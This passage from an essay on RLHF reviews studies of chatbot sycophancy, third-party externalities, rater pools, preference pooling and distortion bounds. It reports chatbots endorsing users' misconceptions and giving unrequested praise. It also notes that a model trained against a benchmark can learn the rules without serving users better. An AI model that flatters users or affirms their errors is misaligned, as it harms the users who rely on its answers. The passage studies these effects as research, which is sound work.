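In the studies so far, users preferred the answer that may have been worse for them. Bo and colleagues found a different problem: users' ratings did not indicate which chatbot was better. They gave 24 students two machine-learning programs to fix, each with four planted errors, such as a data set with ten times as many examples of one category as of the other. The students were familiar with machine learning but were not experts, so they had many wrong ideas about what to fix.

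Each student used two chatbots, one for each program. The chatbots behaved similarly unless a student's message contained a misconception, in which case one endorsed the mistake and the other corrected it. With the chatbot that endorsed mistakes, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent longer following useless advice and did significantly worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

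This study has an unusually clear standard of success, because it is possible to check whether a program works better after the changes. A student's score on one task is only a small part of their welfare, but here it is what they came for. The study may overstate the size of the effect, because a separate AI system that had seen the solutions told both chatbots what each student had misunderstood, and ordinary chatbots rarely get such help. The students rated the two chatbots equally, but with only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest preference for one of them.

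Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one was told to be mildly agreeable, one was told to be strongly agreeable, and one had no special instructions. Before involving human participants, the researchers measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. They also described the same quarrels to it from each party's point of view and counted how often it cleared both parties of blame. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions.

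| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both parties of blame | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% | n/a | n/a |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

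People liked the accuracy-first version least and rated the other three about equally. So users' ratings would neither have rewarded nor penalized the ordinary chatbot for becoming more agreeable. Accuracy under pressure could fall from 60% to 9% without a significant change in how satisfied or respected people felt.

However, participants did not knowingly choose flattery over accuracy. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, while participants discussed matters of opinion, which had no wrong answers for them to notice. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the tone of the criticism more than the criticism itself.

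In a further study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version had given the feedback. The tasks, complaints about the wrong headphones and about noisy neighbours, may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Still, the result suggests that a sycophantic chatbot does not always leave its users worse off.

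### A month with a friendly chatbot

A single conversation is a poor test of whether a chatbot improves someone's life. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one chatbot and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions sought a relationship by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest in the user, while others were cool and formal. The researchers controlled the degree of warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which worked more reliably than written instructions.

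Averaged over the month, people's mood right after talking to the relationship-seeking versions was 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale than after talking to the formal versions, adjusting for their mood beforehand. The improvement in mood shrank by 0.12 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions, compared with 0.04 for the formal ones. If both declines were steady, the difference fell from roughly 3.3 points at the start of the month to 1.8 at the end.

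Before and after the month, participants also answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm.

A hedonist should count the better moods as a benefit. But a lift of two or three points after a short chat is small, and it apparently did not carry over into how people felt generally. After a month, people who had discussed personal and emotional topics were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because discussing politics helped people, more than because the emotional conversations harmed them.

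In the trial, ratings also depended on when users were asked and what they were asked. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because they found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the formal ones more so. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both kinds all month. A developer who relied on engagement ratings from the first day would therefore overestimate how much users would value the chatbot's friendliness later.

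Even as people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, they grew sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. The classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction. But it suggests that a developer who measured success by return visits could reward a chatbot that its users enjoy less and less.

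### Users who dislike flattery, and users who want it

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large online forum about ChatGPT. It found that many users were irritated by the chatbot's flattery and had worked out ways to detect it. One person with a start-up tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others asked a second chatbot for its opinion or presented their own work as someone else's. If most users were this alert, flattery would lower ratings and the gap would be much smaller.

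But these people had chosen to discuss the subject, and the researchers had searched for posts that mentioned it. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study, who had no such interest, noticed nothing. Both findings would make sense if people easily recognise gushing praise but have trouble recognising agreement with their own mistakes, since a mistaken belief seems correct to the person who holds it.

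Users do seem to give lower ratings to the more obvious excesses. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and the most intense version somewhat less. The level they liked best was close to that of a typical model released in 2025. User feedback may therefore keep a chatbot from becoming absurdly effusive while still rewarding it for being somewhat more affirming than is good for people.

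A harder objection is that some people need affirmation. Noshin and colleagues describe users with trauma, mental illness or long isolation who seek agreeable responses for emotional support, and they warn against trying to eliminate sycophancy altogether. Meng similarly suggests that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and so be used less. A lonely person who stops using a chatbot because it keeps correcting them doesn't benefit from its honesty.

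Noshin and colleagues studied what people wrote online, so their evidence shows that some users feel helped but not how they fared later. Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit, but their participants came from the general population, and a benefit to a small, distressed minority could disappear in the average. Sharma and colleagues mention another randomised trial, in which Luettgau and colleagues also found no lasting improvement in wellbeing, although people readily followed the chatbot's personal advice. We can't learn much about people in a crisis from either trial.

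Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for both sympathy and endorsement. A chatbot can tell the woman that three weeks of dirty dishes would make anyone angry without telling her that she was right to leave the note. Cheng and colleagues measured the endorsement of actions, and in their experiment a warmer tone did not change how endorsement affected people's judgment. This suggests that a developer could keep much of the comfort and drop the endorsement. A user's overall rating helps little with that, because a thumbs-up may be for the sympathy, the endorsement or both.

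The studies are also short, and the longest ran for a month. Over a year, users might learn to discount a chatbot's praise, or they might equally lose the habit of consulting people who disagree with them. Cheng and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their participants had only one conversation each.

### Do wellbeing tests measure the gap?

Developers and researchers have started to test chatbots for behaviour that might harm their users, whatever the users think of it. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with input from psychologists and online safety specialists. Among other things, the code rules out unrequested praise, going along with users when they are wrong, claiming to have human experiences, and prolonging a conversation beyond what the user wanted. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, which were either real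 messages to ChatGPT or rewritten versions of real ones. An AI judge checked each chatbot's replies against the rules that the message might lead it to break, for a total of 3,147 checks per model.

The 26 models differed enormously. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Grok-3 had broken them in 67.3% only 19 months earlier. More capable models did not always do better, and giving a model more time to think made no real difference. These results are a reason not to assume that Cheng and colleagues' figures, which come from models of the GPT-4o generation, still describe the latest products. They don't show that the problem has gone away, since unrequested praise appeared in 54% of the relevant checks across all the models. (The researchers selected messages that had led earlier models to break the rules,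 so rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower.)

EUDAIMONIA does not measure the gap between users' ratings and their welfare, because nobody in it rates a conversation they had or reports how their life went afterwards. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, rather than as a demonstrated harm. For example, saying "we" when talking about human beings counts as a violation, but this probably rarely makes anyone's life worse. The code lets an informed adult override its defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

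The test is better understood as a careful spectator's standard. Experts decided in advance what is likely to be good for users, and an AI judge applied their decisions to individual replies. That may well be more reliable than asking users whether they felt flattered, but it depends on the experts being right about what harms people. Training a chatbot to score well on the test would also carry the usual risk that the chatbot might learn the rules without becoming any better for its users.

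Measuring the gap requires both a rating and a later outcome from the same people, preferably randomly assigned to different chatbots. Kirk and colleagues' trial does this for one trait, relationship-seeking. Averaged over the month, the relationship-seeking versions were rated 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the formal ones, but their users' emotional health was no better. For advice about a quarrel, an equivalent trial would have to ask users weeks later whether they had apologised, whether they were still on speaking terms with the other person, and whether they were glad of it.

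## What happens to people who are affected but never rate?

A man wants to get rid of an old sofa before his new one arrives in the morning, and he asks a chatbot what to do. One possible answer is to leave it on the pavement after dark. The other is to book the council's £30 collection for Thursday and keep both sofas until then. If he leaves it on the pavement, it will block his next-door neighbour's gate and make her miss her train, and the man opposite will spend his Saturday taking it to the tip. The invented figures below show how much better or worse off each person would be under each answer.

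| | Leave it on the pavement | Book the collection |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 3 | 1 |
| The next-door neighbour | −4 | 0 |
| The man opposite | −2 | 0 |
| Total if only the user rates | 3 | 1 |
| Total for everyone | −3 | 1 |

A user who rates the answers by his own welfare prefers the pavement with probability 0.88, and training at the penalty used earlier (β = 0.2) makes the chatbot give that answer more than 99.9% of the time. The user has judged his own interests correctly and the chatbot hasn't flattered him, but his ratings don't count the neighbours' losses. Economists call such effects externalities, which *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes as benefits or drawbacks to third parties that an optimiser's objective leaves out.

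Stakeholders other than the user can still influence the reward if raters care about them. If a rater counts each neighbour's welfare at a fraction w of the user's, the pavement answer scores 3 − 6w and the collection scores 1, so the rater prefers the collection when w is above one third. But the rater also has to know who will suffer, and the user never mentioned a gate. A rater who thinks only of the man opposite scores the pavement answer at 3 − 2w, which is above 1 whenever w is below 1. Even if this rater cares about everybody equally (w = 1), the two answers get the same score.

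Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers its effects on everyone else. They expect better engineering to help mainly with direct alignment, and look to governance to settle the conflicts between people that social alignment involves. In the sofa example, improving direct alignment would make things worse for the neighbours, because a chatbot that served the user perfectly would always recommend leaving the sofa on the pavement.

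The users themselves can end up worse off. Suppose the three neighbours each get rid of one sofa, so that each takes each of the three roles once. If they all follow the pavement answer, each ends up with 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, compared with 1 if they all book the collection. Yet each would rate the pavement answer higher on the day they asked.

### Approving of a car and riding in it

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found a conflict of this kind in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which reports online surveys of Americans. They described self-driving cars in crashes where somebody had to die. In one survey, 76% of people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them and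 a family member, and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

People answered the moral question as spectators judging the car, and the question about buying as customers deciding whether to bear its risks. A car trained on spectators' verdicts would therefore protect pedestrians, while one trained on customers' preferences would protect customers. Pedestrians, who don't choose the car, have the most to lose from the second one.

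The answers about buying don't show that the moral judgment was wrong. A man can sincerely believe that cars should save the greater number and still refuse to put his daughter in one. But the car spectators prefer can't save anyone if people won't buy it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring such cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer vehicles. The problem is milder for chatbots, where a user who dislikes hearing about his neighbour's gate can take his question to a competitor.

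These were hypothetical choices about very rare crashes, so the exact figures don't matter much. The surveys do show that the same people can give opposite rankings depending on whether they answer as spectators or as customers.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares rating with voting. Theories of voting usually assume a fixed set of voters who rank all the candidates. In RLHF, the raters may not represent the population, each rater sees only a few outputs, and the reward model must score outputs that no rater has seen. If a group is missing from the rater pool, how well the reward model reflects its preferences therefore depends on how closely the raters' preferences happen to match them.

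Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven openly available reward models matched the opinions of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Yang had each model score every possible answer to 493 opinion survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with each group's actual answers. Some models matched people in general much better than others, but they tended to match the same groups well and the same groups badly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of the groups. People from the South and those with less formal education were among the best matched, while Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were among the worst. Telling a model which group to represent did not remove these differences.

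These results may be flawed because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will produce nearly even percentages, which look more like the opinions of a divided group than those of a group with firm views. Yang also did not vary the raters, so we can't tell from the study whether the choice of raters caused the pattern. And a model whose answers match a group's political opinions doesn't necessarily give that group's members better advice.

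Research on hateful speech compares spectators and stakeholders more directly, because a post has a target. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) point out that members of the targeted group often disagree with the majority of annotators about whether a post is offensive. Their system predicted each annotator's rating separately, guessed which group the post was about, and combined the two to predict that group's ratings. Its predictions were 22% better than those of a system that ignored differences between annotators.

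Majority voting can easily hide such disagreements. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and three random annotators label each post, 86% of posts about the group get no label from its members. They form a majority on fewer than 1% of these posts.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to label 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because agreement among annotators was only moderate and two panels from the same group would also have differed sometimes. But the differences also followed a pattern. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+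 people, yet they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people.

Outsiders' errors therefore ran in opposite directions for different groups, as they seem to for physical and mental illness, so a single correction would not remove them. Overestimating harm can also hurt a group, because a moderation system trained on outsiders' labels may delete what the group's members say about themselves. Existing moderation tools matched the targeted groups' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

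Raters can still disagree often even when they are better chosen. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in a widely used collection. Among the test posts they disagreed on, 42.6% were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". These annotators all thought the post was bad but disagreed about how bad, and a majority label does not record that disagreement.

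### What pooling does to a strong preference

Most reward models combine everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. In an ordinary Borda election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. In reward learning, an output's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another output. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count.

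Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and have no interest in the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. This version of their example uses invented numbers and assumes that each student always picks the output worth most to them.

| | Essay tips | Campus visits | Pell Grant |
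|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to each of 80 well-off students | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Worth to each of 20 low-income students | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Average worth | 3 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 90% | 40% | 20% |

Information about the grant has the highest average worth and the lowest Borda count. The low-income students did rate the outputs, but their comparisons recorded only that they preferred the grant, not that it might determine whether they could afford to go.

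A better analysis of the same comparisons would not solve this, because every student would make the same choices if the grant were worth 4 to each low-income student instead of 20. Its average worth would then be 1.6, and essay tips would be the best output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons from a mixed population can't always reveal which output has the highest average utility.

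Pooling can also go wrong when the majority is right. Suppose three of five raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Output A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B loses to A but always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and ranks first overall. If A matters a great deal to the three who put it first, it is also best for average welfare. Without C, A would win, even though nobody ranks C first. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a related weakness is that adding near-copies of an output can change the winner.

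This second failure depends on how developers collect the labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison. Labeling this way would fix the problem for output A but would not help the low-income students, because the majority preferred the essay tips.

Giving strong preferences more weight risks catering to whoever has the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. The neighbours who wanted to ban the man from dancing in the park could have won with fewer people if they had felt more strongly. A strong preference deserves more weight when it reflects a large effect on the person's own life, as it does for the students who need the grant.

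### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare a training method can lose in this way. They divide the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility the trained model achieves. The method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best result. For the students, choosing essay tips gives a ratio of 4.8/3 = 1.6, though this is not the worst case.

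In their model, each output is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. People choose between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where an output's reward r is s times its worth to the person choosing. The larger s is, the more reliably people pick what is better for them.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

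however many people take part. An alternative called Nash learning achieves exactly this. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF can do worse. If the developer places no limit on how far training may move the model, its distortion is at most D², and for large s it is at least about s, roughly twice D.

| s | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper bound for RLHF with no limit on training (D²) |
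|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. Inconsistent choices reveal how strong a preference is, because someone who barely prefers one output will often pick the other. If everyone always picks what is better for them, their choices don't show whether a preference is mild or strong.

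To see where the loss comes from, suppose s is 5 and one special output is worth 1 to 9.2% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other output is worth 0.04 to the majority and nothing to the minority. The minority almost always votes for the special output and the majority votes against it slightly more often than not, so it wins half of its comparisons. The other outputs also win half of their comparisons with one another. The labels therefore can't distinguish the special output from the others, although its average worth is 0.092 and theirs is 0.036. A developer choosing among hundreds of outputs would almost certainly miss it.

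RLHF does worse when the developer also keeps the trained model close to the starting model, as developers usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. A single set of scores can't fit everybody's comparisons, so the reward model fits the common comparisons well and the rare ones badly. If the starting model hardly ever produces the outputs that raters compared most often, training selects among outputs with unreliable scores. Nash learning's guarantee still holds in this setting.

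These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose far less. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a later paper whose title includes the phrase "a decent utilitarian aligner", referring to RLHF. More importantly for stakeholders who aren't users, distortion compares a model with the best result for the people whose preferences the method samples. If every user prefers to leave sofas on the pavement, a chatbot that always recommends this has a distortion ratio of 1, the best possible, because the calculation leaves out the neighbours.

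### Effects that cancel only on average

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take account of effects on other people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, and that the questions in training resemble those that users later ask. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model trained on pooled labels has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a simple lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the labellers at random and gives the answer that this person would choose. If 80% of labels favour the pavement, the sofa goes on the pavement 80% of the time. (This corresponds to a fairly strong training penalty of β = 1. With a weaker penalty, the majority gets its way more often.)

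The lottery draws only from people who labelled the question. Its result depends on who the labellers are and how many labels each contributes. Developers may never have thought of this as a decision about whose interests count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then ask how welfare would change if the developer adjusted the mix of labels. They define a training source as one person answering one question:

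1. Give one source slightly more weight, and all the others slightly less.
2. Retrain the model, and work out how much total welfare rises or falls. This is the source's marginal effect.
3. Repeat this for every source.

These effects average zero across the sources at the RLHF solution, whereas every effect is zero at the best possible weighting. For example, RLHF can stop when four equally weighted sources have effects of +4, +2, −1 and −5, even though the developer could still improve welfare by giving more weight to the first two sources and less to the others.

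The average condition is very little reassurance, because any mix of sources meets it, including a terrible one. Increasing all the weights in proportion doesn't change the mix, so it can't change the trained model, and the effects must therefore average zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to real choices that 2,387 annotators made between chatbot answers. They estimated each annotator's preferences and calculated how well different models would serve that person. Under RLHF, some annotators were worse off than if the model had picked between the answers at random. Some were also worse off under a model that maximised total welfare, so harm to some people does not by itself prove that pooling has failed. The researchers measured welfare by the annotators' estimated preferences and did not include what happened to anyone after reading an answer.

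### Children, animals and people not yet born

An adult neighbour could in principle rate an answer about a sofa, but some stakeholders could never rate answers and can affect the reward only if someone else speaks for them.

Suppose a mother asks how to keep her toddler quiet on a long flight. One answer suggests games and snacks, and the other suggests a medicine that makes children drowsy as a side effect. The mother knows her child far better than an annotator does, but she also wants a quiet flight for herself. A children's nurse who isn't on the flight may know more about the medicine's risks and has no reason to play them down. The child might form an opinion as an adult, but that would be too late to collect as a hindsight rating.

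Hens can't rate answers about how many of them to keep in a shed, but researchers can gather evidence of what they want by watching which floor they choose and how hard they will push a door to reach a nest. Somebody still has to interpret that evidence and decide how much a hen's welfare counts, so if the only raters are egg farmers, the hens depend on the farmers' sympathy.

Future people provide no evidence of their preferences. A town engineer might ask a chatbot to compare two landfill linings, the cheaper of which will leak in eighty years. People will probably still want clean water then, but nobody can ask them how much they would mind the leak. Some decisions also affect which people will exist, which makes it hard to say that a leak has made any particular person's life worse than it would otherwise have been.

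These cases provide the strongest argument for keeping spectators. Earlier evidence that spectators misjudge how other people fare and project their own ideals is a reason to ask the stakeholder instead, but here the stakeholder can't answer. Harsanyi's impartial observer could imagine being the toddler as easily as being the mother, whereas training on users' ratings alone leaves the toddler out unless the mother considers her when rating.

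Annotators may represent people and animals who never rate poorly. Few annotators are complete spectators in these cases, since they eat eggs and everyone alive today may benefit from costs that fall on later generations. They may also forget that a hen or an unborn person is affected at all. A developer who wants these interests to count therefore needs raters with relevant knowledge, such as vets and children's nurses, and instructions on whose interests to consider. Whether such raters should have the authority to decide for others is a separate question.

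### Panels, weights and separate models

The obvious remedy for adults who are affected but aren't users is to ask them. A developer can't find the neighbour in every conversation, but could recruit people who have had rubbish dumped outside their homes to rate answers about getting rid of furniture, and these raters might think of the gate. *ModelCitizens* took a similar approach, and a model Suvarna and colleagues trained on the targeted groups' labels matched those labels better than existing tools did.

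Panels have limits too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that comparing insiders with outsiders still treats everyone in a community as having the same view, although members may disagree even about whether a slur is offensive. Panel members also have a stake, and may give the user too little weight. They may also exaggerate their preferences, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller can always gain by doing so when labels reflect how strongly people feel.

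A developer could instead keep the existing raters and give more weight to some of them. This can help the students who need the Pell Grant if the developer knows which labels are theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the weights can vary by person and question, reweighting can produce any weighted average of the raters' preferences. But on every question, the result must lie between the most extreme raters' preferences, so reweighting can't match the preference of someone who never rates if it falls outside that range. If every rater prefers the pavement answer by at least 1 point, no choice of weights will produce a model that prefers the collection.

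A third remedy is to give different users different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that trains one model to adapt to the groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. It achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. With ordinary Nash learning, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning the best fixed choice for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. With the new method, distortion averaged 1.08.

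This would work well for the students, because telling one student about the Pell Grant doesn't harm the others. Coffee is an even easier case, since a cup affects only the person who drinks it. But a model that adapts to people with old sofas will tell them even more reliably to leave the sofas on the pavement. Brodkey and colleagues count only the utility that users get from their own answers. The neighbours' interests conflict with the user's, so a more accurate picture of what the user wants doesn't help them.

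Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a remedy that does address conflicts of interest. The developer maximises total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In their data on chatbot answers, this removed the worst harms but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. However, to set a floor for the next-door neighbour, the developer would need someone to estimate how much a blocked gate matters to her.

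## What should the reward stand for: approval, preference or welfare?

A developer who asks someone to rate the two answers about the sofa might want the rater to apply the company's policy, to report how much trouble a blocked gate causes, or to decide on the public's behalf what chatbots may recommend. Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority, and finds that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

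### Three jobs for an annotator

In the extension role, annotators judge cases that the designers have no time for, and try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT this way in 2022, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the designers think such an annotator has judged a case wrongly, they have no reason to defer to the annotator's verdict.

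Annotators who give evidence tell the designers something they don't know, either a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Anthropic's researchers used annotators in roughly this way in 2022, when they let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement.

A verdict with authority counts because of who gave it, even if the designers think it is mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have such authority. A random or representative group might have it, acting as a sort of small legislature, if the developer had agreed to let the group decide.

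| | Extension | Evidence of a fact | Evidence of a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should rate | People who judge as the designers do | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample | A random or representative sample |
| What to ask about the sofa | Which answer fits our policy? | Which answer will cause less trouble in the street? | Would most people here think it rude to leave a sofa out? | Should a chatbot be allowed to recommend this? |
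| What disagreement means | Someone has misread the designers | Someone is wrong | The community is divided | People want different things and need a fair way to decide |

Suppose 60% of annotators favour one answer. If they are judging a matter of fact, and each is right 60% of the time independently of the others, a majority of 25 annotators will be right about 85% of the time. The developer can then reasonably treat the minority as mistaken. But if each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because most people overlook the same relevant fact, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time. If the annotations are meant to show what a community thinks, the 60% is the finding, and recording only "yes" loses most of that information. If the annotators have the authority to decide the question, majority rule may be fair, though it is fairer when the minority has a chance of winning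 on other questions.

A rating can be good evidence without giving the rater the right to decide. A children's nurse knows more than most mothers about a medicine that makes toddlers drowsy, but she has no right to decide how a family she has never met should travel. Conversely, the woman with the untidy flatmate misjudged the effects of her firm message, but whether to apologise is still her decision. Much of the evidence against spectators, such as healthy people's low valuations of life with an illness, shows that they can judge other people's situations poorly, but it doesn't settle whether they should be allowed to decide.

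Some verdicts have both kinds of weight. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund on juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picks jurors at random. Extension and authority can't be combined this way, because a developer who drops annotators for disagreeing with the designers removes the independence that would have given the group its authority. If the developer then announced that the public had decided, it would be shifting responsibility to people who never had control.

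Coyne recommends collecting different ratings for different questions. Designers may decide a chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge should judge its advice on doses, and a representative group should decide whether it takes sides in a political controversy. Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each rating counts when they conflict.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

All three roles assume that the annotator has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators don't. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Other people form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

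Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public data sets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs in one data set and 36% of 673 pairs in the other. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harmfulness score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

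In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the annotator had rated the same exchange twice. The researchers judged that 25 of these reflected no preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a careless or confused reading, and 1 a real opinion that had not yet settled. They based these judgments largely on what the exchanges said, reasoning that people don't have deep feelings about greetings. The proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most annotations are meaningless.

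Leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards leniency among the others. The gap may instead have arisen without any such bias, because random answers average about 50 and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

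Scores on a 100-point scale may also be less stable than choices between two answers. An annotator who gives an answer 87 one month and 54 the next might prefer it to the alternative both times. Random choices do limited damage. If 30% of the annotators judging the quarrel over the dishes had chosen at random, the share preferring the affirming answer would have risen from 27% to 34%. A chatbot trained with the penalty used earlier (β = 0.2) would then affirm the woman about 3% of the time instead of just under 1%.

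Shared reactions to wording are more dangerous than individual ones, because they don't cancel out and a chatbot can learn to produce wording that triggers them. If different wording would have reversed a representative panel's vote, the developer has poor evidence of what people want and not much of a mandate.

### Approval by an informed, impartial spectator

The feedback a developer collects can differ from the goal it is used to pursue. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which is useful information about what they enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the stories once the copyright holders' claims are also considered. Similarly, a developer could aim at welfare and use approval to estimate it. To be the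 target itself, approval would have to be worth having even when it conflicted with welfare.

One argument for aiming at a spectator's approval is that a spectator has no reason to favour the person typing. A spectator would consider the flatmate and the man with a sofa outside his house, although nobody asked them. Giving real spectators and stakeholders the facts also helps them agree, as Konow's students nearly did about the pulp mill. And a spectator can respond to things that a count of benefits omits, such as a broken promise or who started a quarrel.

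However, no real annotator can be the spectator this target requires, because annotators hear one side of the story and have only a few minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it far from clear how to put ideal observer theories into practice. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, lists three older objections to Smith's version: the imagined spectator absorbs the biases of the surrounding society, there is no clear procedure for consulting him, and we can't tell in advance whether his advice is justified.

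A defender can reply that an approximation is enough. Developers can give annotators more facts, let them hear from the other person or show them what happened afterwards. Tomczak suggests that an AI system could serve as another spectator, because it can learn from a much wider range of circumstances than one person could experience. Tomczak thought the systems of 2023 were too limited for this role, particularly in understanding emotions. Current models can draw on far more facts than any annotator can.

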